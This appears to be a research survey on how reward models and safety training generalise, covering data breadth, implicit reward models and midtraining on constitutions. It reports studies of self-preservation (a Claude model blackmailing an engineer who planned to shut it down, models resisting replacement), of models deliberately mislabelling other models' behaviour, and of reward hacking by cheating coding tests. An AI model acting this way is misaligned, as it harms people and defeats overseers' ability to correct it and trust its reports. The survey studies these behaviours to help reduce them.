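Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's prediction about data size on language models. They took 1,000 English prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward the proxy reached at any $n$.

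If the ceiling follows the formula, this peak should grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table shows the share of variation ($R^2$) that this curve and three alternatives each explain under best-of-n sampling.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
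| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the predicted curve explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation for every proxy size. The fit was slightly worse with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones. For the smallest proxy, the results were consistent with both $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. Both imply that each doubling of the data brings a small and similar improvement, and the results clearly rule out anything much faster.

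Each curve had a free starting point and slope, so the fits confirm the shape of the law but not the sizes of the gains in the worked example. The fits are good even though the theory assumes that the gold rewards for each prompt are normally distributed, and they weren't. The team did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. They instead reweighted the sampled responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, and the results were almost the same.

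The main difficulty for the question of breadth is that the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Because the number of comparisons rose in exact proportion to the number of prompts, the $\log M$ curve would fit just as well with prompts on the horizontal axis. Some of the apparent benefit of more data may therefore come from broader data. Separating these effects would take, for example, one run with 30,000 comparisons spread over 100 prompts and another with the same number spread over 10,000 prompts.

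### More prompts or more answers

Two other studies compared ways of allocating a fixed amount of labelling and reached opposite conclusions. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one series of runs, they used all 11,000 questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. The reward models then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems. For datasets of the same size, more questions consistently gave better results than more solutions per question, and the difference was larger with 64 answers.

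Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that using more answers per prompt worked better than using more prompts. They fine-tuned policies on HH-RLHF, varying the number of answers per prompt while keeping the total at 48,000 ranked answers, and scored the results with a separate reward model. The table shows the scores for a training method that learns from the whole ranking.

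| | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers each | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons implied | 24,000 | 48,000 | 72,000 |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The second row of the table may explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues measured the amount of data by the number of answers, but a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so the runs with fewer prompts had three times as many comparisons to learn from. The extra answers for each prompt also came from two further models, so they added new sources as well as more text. When Song and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, which imitates only the top answer, the best of four was likely to be better than the best of two.

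The two studies also covered different ranges. Going from two answers to four adds a lot, while going from 5 solutions to 40 may mostly add repetition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports this reading. It used a gold reward model to compare answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same prompt. The cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the answers to each prompt were alike. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. The most valuable kind of variety seems to be whichever kind the dataset lacks. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that adding more responses per prompt to the data used to test reward models brought quickly diminishing returns.

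Song and colleagues doubted that a count of prompts was a good measure of breadth, since many prompts repeat each other. They proposed

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\text{distinct two-token sequences}}{\text{all two-token sequences}} \times \sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts. Reward scores rose in a nearly straight line with this measure, with about a quarter of the squared error of a straight line through the plain count. But scores level off as data grow, and so does a square root, so the word sequences may have contributed little to the better fit.

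A small follow-up is more informative because it compared prompt sets of the same size. It extended a set of 6,000 prompts to 12,000, either by adding prompts at random or by choosing new ones that shared few word sequences with the existing prompts. The more diverse set gave higher scores in five of six comparisons, by at most 0.9 points, and a lower score in the sixth. More varied wording probably helps a little, but less than adding a third or fourth answer to each prompt.

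None of these experiments tested behaviour far from the training data, although Hou and colleagues came close in another part of their study. They trained reward models to judge each step of a solution, but only had step-by-step labels for mathematics. On mathematics problems, these models consistently chose better answers than reward models trained on final results alone. Success with these narrow labels did not predict whether the models would do better or worse on science and coding questions. The 9-billion-parameter version did better on coding and worse on science, and the 32-billion-parameter version did the reverse.

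### More prompts without more judgements

A developer can also broaden the prompts used to train the policy while keeping the same reward model. This costs much less than new labels, but it adds no comparisons, so in the selection model it does not raise the data ceiling. Consistent with this, when Hou and colleagues trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose steadily, but its results on mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

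Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw the same problem at ByteDance on a larger scale. They added 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million, but performance did not improve. Test scores peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, the team looked at the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer on about 90% of these prompts. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained phrasing patterns that inflated the score. These problems were more common and more severe at higher rewards.

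They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, adjusting for task type, and added them to the original million. A model of about 150 billion parameters trained with the combined prompts scored 35.1 on the team's harder test set, up from 34.0 with the original prompts alone. In a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

This is good evidence that a very high reward on a prompt indicates bad behaviour, but it is also evidence against the warning about narrower feedback, because the remedy was a smaller set of prompts. The type of feedback also affected how long training kept helping. Scores improved for the whole run on tasks that a program could check, such as running code against tests. They improved until about step 2,800 when the reward model had a correct answer for comparison, and until about step 2,100 when it had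 only a good answer picked by another reward model. Feedback that is hard to exploit seems to postpone over-optimisation more effectively than a wider range of prompts does.

### Two reward models from the same data

In all of these experiments, a separate model supplied the reward. DPO doesn't use one, but its policy implies a reward for every response. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier work found the same rise and fall in methods of this kind, so the accuracy of the implied reward on unfamiliar data matters.

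In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On the training dataset the two kinds were evenly matched, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other five, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

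The difference affected policies too. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a reward model labelled fresh answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the result depends on what changes between training and testing. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models, on either general chat data or mathematics, and measured accuracy on three kinds of test.

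| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
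| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Both explicit and implicit reward models fit the pattern the warning describes. Training on mathematics alone gave much higher accuracy on familiar examples than training on general chat, but accuracy close to chance on other subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the tests differ in difficulty and the two groups of models faced different unfamiliar subjects. It also covers only reward models, not policies. Still, it is one of the few results in which narrower data, a better score and worse generalisation appear together.

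The gap between the two columns has a different cause. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words. When training makes one wording more likely, it has to make others less likely, and those may include wordings with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that in a simplified case, with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model that fits its training data perfectly still does no better than chance on words that weren't in that data.

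They also built an extreme example in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote just four answers that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers with 100% accuracy, even for new statements. When the same answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. A developer could not have predicted which reward model would fail from the narrowness of the feedback or from the original scores, because both were the same for the two kinds of model.

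## Whether constitutional and safety training carries over to new situations

In constitutional and safety training, researchers have trained models on one kind of situation and tested them on another. These tests give the most direct evidence on whether a policy's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Constitutional training in chat

Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 and tested it on conversations much like those in its training data. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. By this measure, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and they almost never gave evasive answers. But the tests couldn't show how the models would behave in a different setting.

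One of the older models was tested under a different standard from the one used in its training. Anthropic's earlier raters had often preferred evasive refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 tests, the team told crowdworkers to choose between equally harmless answers by preferring the one that explained the problem. Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of the model trained on the earlier ratings fell late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming increasingly evasive because its reward model had learned to reward evasion.

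The constitutional models were also over-trained, which produced the harsh replies and stock reassurances described earlier. The team reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by moving the AI judge's preference labels closer to 50%. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the reward gaps small, worked better. Neither remedy added new kinds of situations to the feedback.

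### From chat to agents

By 2025, developers were giving models tools and letting them act with little supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Tests like this are called honeypot evaluations because they offer the model a tempting way to misbehave.

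Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the misalignment arose mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training lacked tools, though they also considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded it. When they ran a smaller version of the alignment training on a smaller Claude model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction.

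*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in a test involving financial transactions. Models that followed the rules perfectly in text could behave in high-risk ways once they had tools.

Both findings fit the warning, because good results in one format did not carry over to another. But the missing tools were enough reason to worry about Claude 4, regardless of its chat scores.

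### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like the ones Claude had failed. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of responses and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypot evaluations for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

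| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, responses checked by an AI judge | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get better responses, the team added instructions to the prompt, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed them before training. The AI judge also filtered out every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, so the model trained on about 10,000 examples of correct behavior in situations much like the test. It still misbehaved in 15% of cases.

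Two of the training transcripts show the difference. In one without the added instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a competitor, but most of its reasoning is about its own goals. In one with them, an AI refuses to falsify performance data, explains that this would be deceptive, and plans to object openly to the unfair measure its employer uses. Both AIs do the right thing, but only the second gives much of a reason that would apply in other situations. The team repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

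In one variant, the team strengthened the temptation by putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training, and misalignment fell further. These examples distinguish good behavior from simple obedience, because a model that just obeyed the instruction would no longer match them.

The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model used in RLHF, which Anthropic calls the preference model. Training on the transcripts it scored highly produced a worse model than training on those that passed the AI judge's yes-or-no check for misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in this setting. This is unusually direct evidence about a training score, since a reward learned mostly from chats was a worse guide to an agent's conduct than a simple check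 for misbehaviour.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset, which the team calls "difficult advice", contained no honeypots. In it, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asks the assistant what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a new limit by itself, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing quick automatic responses only where they are easy to reverse.

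Training on three million tokens of such conversations reduced misalignment on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data. The model trained on the conversations also did best on an automated audit of a much wider range of misbehaviour, where honeypot training did not reduce misalignment.

The same result of about 1% therefore meant different things for the two models. For the model trained on honeypots, it was a training score, because the tests were like the training cases. For the model trained on advice, it measured behaviour in an unfamiliar kind of situation. A developer who compared only the two percentages would have thought the models equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on scenarios like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

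Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues give no figures for this difference. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in size and in other parts of their training, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

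Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in new scenarios, both in recent Claude models and in other companies' models. In one scenario, Claude models grading other models' behaviour gave labels they had reason to know were wrong, because the right labels would have trained away behaviour they considered ethical. The researchers deliberately searched for such failures, so their results show that a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation doesn't rule out misbehaviour in other scenarios, but not how common misbehaviour is in ordinary use.

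### Which dataset was narrower?

The warning seems to explain why honeypot training generalised badly, until one asks which of the two datasets was narrower.

| | Honeypots | Difficult advice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Up to 85 million tokens | 3 million tokens |
| The AI's role | Acts on its own | Only gives advice in a chat |
| Situations | An AI is tempted to pursue its goal unethically | A user is tempted to break a norm or avoid oversight |
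| Source of principles | A few added instructions | Many sections of the constitution |
| Similarity to the honeypot evaluations | High | Low |

The advice data were much smaller and contained only chats, so the dataset that was narrower by amount or format generalised better, which contradicts the warning. But the advice data's principles were probably broader, and by that measure the result supports the warning. Someone who already knew the result could choose the measure that gave the answer they wanted.

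The last row gives a clearer explanation. A model can learn to do well on synthetic honeypots by recognising a familiar kind of story and declining the bait. The advice data contain no bait for the AI, so this shortcut would not work there, and the model has to learn something about why certain actions are wrong.

The quality of the answers mattered too. To make the advice data, the team had Claude draft and improve dilemmas, answer them with a relevant part of the constitution in view, and then rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the step that improved the dilemmas, misalignment on the honeypots rose from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance. Without the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, close to the original 22%, so varied dilemmas did little good without carefully written answers. The team could test more directly how much breadth matters by giving the honeypot responses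 the same rewrite and then running the broader audit on models trained on equal amounts of each kind of data.

These experiments tested only part of the warning, because most used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to over-optimise. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. All the work comes from one company, which also wrote the evaluations, and most of it used small and medium-sized Claude models.

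OpenAI has found that good behaviour learned from narrow data in reinforcement learning can spread to other situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction into otherwise ordinary training data. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data than a model trained with the same computing power but without those conversations. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health.

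The health data covered only one subject, but a fairly broad set of traits. The comparison was with a model that had none of this training, so it shows that feedback on one subject can improve behaviour in others, but not whether feedback on many subjects would have improved it more.

Some evidence also suggests that safe behaviour is especially hard to generalise. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learning from a teacher that performs tasks safely with learning from one that ignores safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to generalise to new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated way that what counts as safe depends on the task. If so, training results could look equally good for both kinds of behaviour and still overstate how well safety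 will carry over.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing how the model predicts AIs will behave before giving it examples of how to behave. They trained a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, on documents written by Claude. These were imitation blog posts, papers and podcasts about Claude's constitution, and stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories specifically targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. They then gave the model a short round of ordinary chat training.

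Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An appendix reports a slightly smaller fall, from over 60% to 25%, for a collection of more than 300 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to earlier sets of documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described how the AI set boundaries or handled criticism of itself in ordinary difficult conversations. The team doesn't know whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

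Kutasov and colleagues found that models which answered open questions in line with the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned to do more than recite it. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

The benefits also lasted through later training. The team took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and ran reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness. All four versions improved, and those that started out better aligned remained better aligned. This is encouraging, but the reward in these tasks favoured the same behaviour as the documents did.

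The clearest test of breadth was a small change to the training environments. The originals covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt, the background instructions that a developer gives a model. The team kept the users' requests the same but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the task. Mixing these environments with the originals still made performance on the honeypots improve faster, by a small but significant amount.

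Here broader feedback did lead to better behaviour in unfamiliar situations, consistent with the warning. But the team changed two things at once, and some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping with a harmful request might seem acceptable. Those prompts made the cases harder as well as more varied, so they may have improved behaviour by preventing the model from relying on a shortcut, such as refusing anything that sounds harmful at first glance.

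### The same examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models can learn different values from the same examples. Their method trains a model on documents about its intended values after pretraining, before it sees any examples of good behaviour. In a simple demonstration, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed it to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

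The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the conversations were identical, no measure of their breadth could have predicted this difference. To predict it, a developer would have needed to know what the models had already learned.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem. They wrote documents explaining why a model should accept being replaced and why good ends don't justify harmful means. Next, they fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations that followed these principles, and tested them as email agents that find information suggesting another model may soon replace them.

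| Training | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. Adding the documents also cut the number of conversations needed for similar performance by a factor of 10 to 60. But this advantage may not last with more training. When trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero misalignment without any documents. That counts against the warning, because those conversations were all single exchanges without tools, while the tests were long tasks that required tools. However, both methods had reached the best possible score by then, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

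The team also extended a list of five rules in two ways, either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding many more detailed rules. Both made models safer, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its rules to excuse a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such excuses was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the added detail and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

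### Rules that the examples leave out

Models trained this way still depend heavily on their examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assigns crews to trading ships in a fictional world. The model can follow a charter that shares out work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

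Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was to pick the cheapest crew even though the charter favoured another. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The model had learned what the examples rewarded, though the result may look like an alarming loss of values. A model that always picked the cheapest crew would match all of the examples, while one that always followed the charter would match 98%. If a small share of the feedback is consistently wrong, as it was here, a model gains the last two percentage points of its training score by abandoning the intended goal. A small share of the training data also had a large effect in CoinRun, but there it helped, because a few randomly placed coins did much to correct the agents.

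In another experiment, the team used examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Models followed those five equally well whether or not they had read about the charter, so their scores on the five did not predict how well they followed the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading the documents helped less when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules and left only descriptions.

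The result closest to the warning that higher reward from narrower feedback predicts worse alignment comes from an invented programming language, Python 4. The documents described eight rules of the language, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size got better at following those four rules and worse at following the other four. But these were coding conventions, and models may treat moral principles differently. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once and note that leading developers may have better methods.

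OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported weaker carry-over. Researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on fictional accounts of AIs that behave either well or badly, using about 340 million tokens in each case. They then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on accounts of good AIs did best and the one trained on accounts of bad AIs did worst. On tests of models acting as agents, these two models and one trained on neither set of accounts did not differ significantly on average.

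Li and colleagues found it essential to follow the documents with examples of aligned behaviour, but the models in this study received none. The documents also contained stories about AIs in general rather than explanations of a constitution for the model itself. The study is therefore evidence that documents alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that they fail when combined with safety training.

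### When later rewards favour misbehaviour

A harder test is whether what a model learns from documents persists through training that rewards the wrong thing. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned more broadly, a form of emergent misalignment. One known remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but doesn't start behaving badly elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether documents could provide the same protection in advance.

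The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this idea. It defended it in debates, applied it to related questions and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran.

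The documents made misalignment worse. Models that were trained on the documents and then learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an overall misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. Models with an inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad character that they were meant to break. However, documents could create a new link. When the team used them to associate cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat started to reason that way about ethical questions.

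In the same experiment, models that cheated successfully earned high rewards with or without the inoculation prompt, but only those without it became broadly misaligned, so a high reward did not always lead to misalignment. When the researchers fixed the flaws that made cheating possible, reinforcement learning in the same environment did not cause broad misalignment. The environment was equally narrow in all these cases, and the misalignment depended on what the model had to do to earn its reward and how the prompt presented it.

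This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. Their documents also promoted good behaviour, while Jose and Stastny's were meant to make bad behaviour seem harmless. Jose and Stastny's study used one model, one environment and probably much less training on documents than a leading developer would use. But it gives a reason to distrust tests that rely only on a model's stated beliefs, since these models passed such tests and still generalised in the wrong direction.

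Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution of several rules through documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems or by cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to do both. When it gave harmful answers, it usually argued that its rules didn't apply. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, the reason given here was loyalty to America, which doesn't obviously explain why a model should refuse to help someone build a weapon.

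Some effects of the constitutional training persisted outside the behaviour that the new rewards encouraged. After learning to cheat on code, the model still cheated less on short writing tasks than a model without the constitutional training. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the model for following the constitution when it answered chat questions during the coding training. It cheated on code just as much, even though some of the questions were about not gaming a measure of success.

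## Checking the data, the reward model and the training run

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by testing finished models. Developers can check for some of them earlier and with less effort, and the same checks help show whether to distrust a high score on narrow feedback in a particular case.

### Training on both and testing on both

The most direct check is a crossed comparison. A developer builds two feedback sets, one narrow and one broad in a named respect, such as topics. The sets need equal numbers of comparisons and answers of equal quality. The developer then trains one copy of the same model on each set, ideally to the same KL divergence, and scores both copies on three test sets: held-out cases from the narrow set, held-out cases from the broad set, and cases unlike either. Developers usually have only two of these six scores, because they test each model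 on the kind of data it trained on.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the share of cases in which each model behaves as intended.

| Invented example | Feedback used in training | Narrow test | Broad test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning holds | Narrow | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Warning holds | Broad | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| Easier test | Narrow | 95% | 83% | 77% |
| Easier test | Broad | 95% | 84% | 78% |

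In both examples, a developer who tested each model only on its own kind of data would see 95% for the narrow run and 84% for the broad one. In the example where the warning holds, the narrow model scores 25 points lower on the broad test than on the narrow one, while the broad model scores 4 points lower. The narrow model is also 18 points behind on the third test. In the other example, the broad model also gets 95% on the narrow test, so the whole 11-point gap comes from the narrow test being easier, and the two models do about equally well on every test. With 500 cases in each test, a difference of less than about five points could be chance.

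One pair of runs isn't enough, because random variation between runs can look like an effect of breadth. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on identical comparisons with different random seeds. The models' accuracy on familiar comparisons hardly varied, but when two of them scored the same 16 new answers, they often gave the highest score to different ones. One pair of runs also can't show whether the score adds anything. Even a result like the first example shows only that narrow feedback produced a worse model, which a developer might have guessed without the score. The developer needs to do several runs on the narrow set and check whether those with higher scores do worse on the third test.

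All this requires at least twice as much training. Comparing only the reward models takes less compute, but it doesn't show how a policy would behave. Razin and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested models trained on two sources of answers against both sources. The choice of the third test can also decide the result. If it resembles the broad set, the broad model has an advantage it may not have elsewhere, so using several different tests is safer.

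### Counting what the data can rule out

Before training, a developer can name a possible shortcut and count the distinguishing cases, which here are the comparisons where the shortcut would pick the wrong answer. If the shortcut is "longer answers are better", a short program can count the comparisons that the shorter answer won. If it is "refuse anything that sounds dangerous", a person or an AI judge has to find harmless requests that sound dangerous and check that a helpful answer won.

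A count of distinguishing cases near zero is a clear warning. A higher count is harder to interpret, because the share needed to correct the agents varied tenfold between grid worlds. Some apparent distinguishing cases may also be labelling mistakes, and a small share of consistently wrong examples can teach the wrong goal, as it did with the trading-ship charter.

The count covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of, and even for those it can fail to reveal a problem. In the human comparisons on helpfulness that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, which gave no sign that raters liked lists. Yet after reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers contained them.

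A related check uses the policy's own early outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built biases into an AI judge. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer health questions, and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Using the first 60 training steps, before the policy had begun to exploit the bonus, they compared how often the feature appeared in answers that really succeeded at the task (a share $s$) and in answers that failed (a share $f$):

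$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{s\,(1-f)}{f\,(1-s)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and failed answers. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of failed ones have it, the ratio is 0.58. The table shows when the policy began to exploit each bias.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
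| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings and similar phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

In both tasks, the policy found a shortcut sooner when the shortcut correlated with success. This fits the argument about distinguishing cases, because the policy loses some genuine reward when it adopts a feature that appears mostly in bad answers. The check needs only a few dozen training steps, but it requires a trustworthy measure of success and a suspected feature to look for. It predicts when exploitation will start better than whether it will happen. In two other runs the policy never exploited the bias, and the team suspects that the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature in the first place.

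Near-duplicate prompts are easier to find. A developer can group prompts that are very similar in wording, or in a numerical representation of their meaning, and count the groups. If 4,000 of 10,000 prompts follow one template, the set contains at most 6,001 different requests. Grouping also reveals near copies in both the training and test data, which raise the test score without showing that the model can handle anything new.

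But deleting near-duplicates can do harm. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are almost identical, but they are useful together because a model that reacts to the word "kill" will get one of them wrong. It is safer to check each group of near-duplicates and keep the prompts that call for different answers. Data with few duplicates can also lack useful variety, as in CoinRun, where the levels all had different layouts but the coin was always in the same place.

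Another quick test is to train a simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, with separate prompts for training and testing. Near-perfect separation coincided with unsafe models in *More is Less*, so high accuracy is a reason to check which features the classifier uses. High accuracy isn't always a bad sign, because if every rejected answer contains dangerous instructions, the classifier may be detecting those. Retraining the classifier on only features that shouldn't matter, such as length, bullet points and stock phrases, gives a clearer result, especially within each subject.

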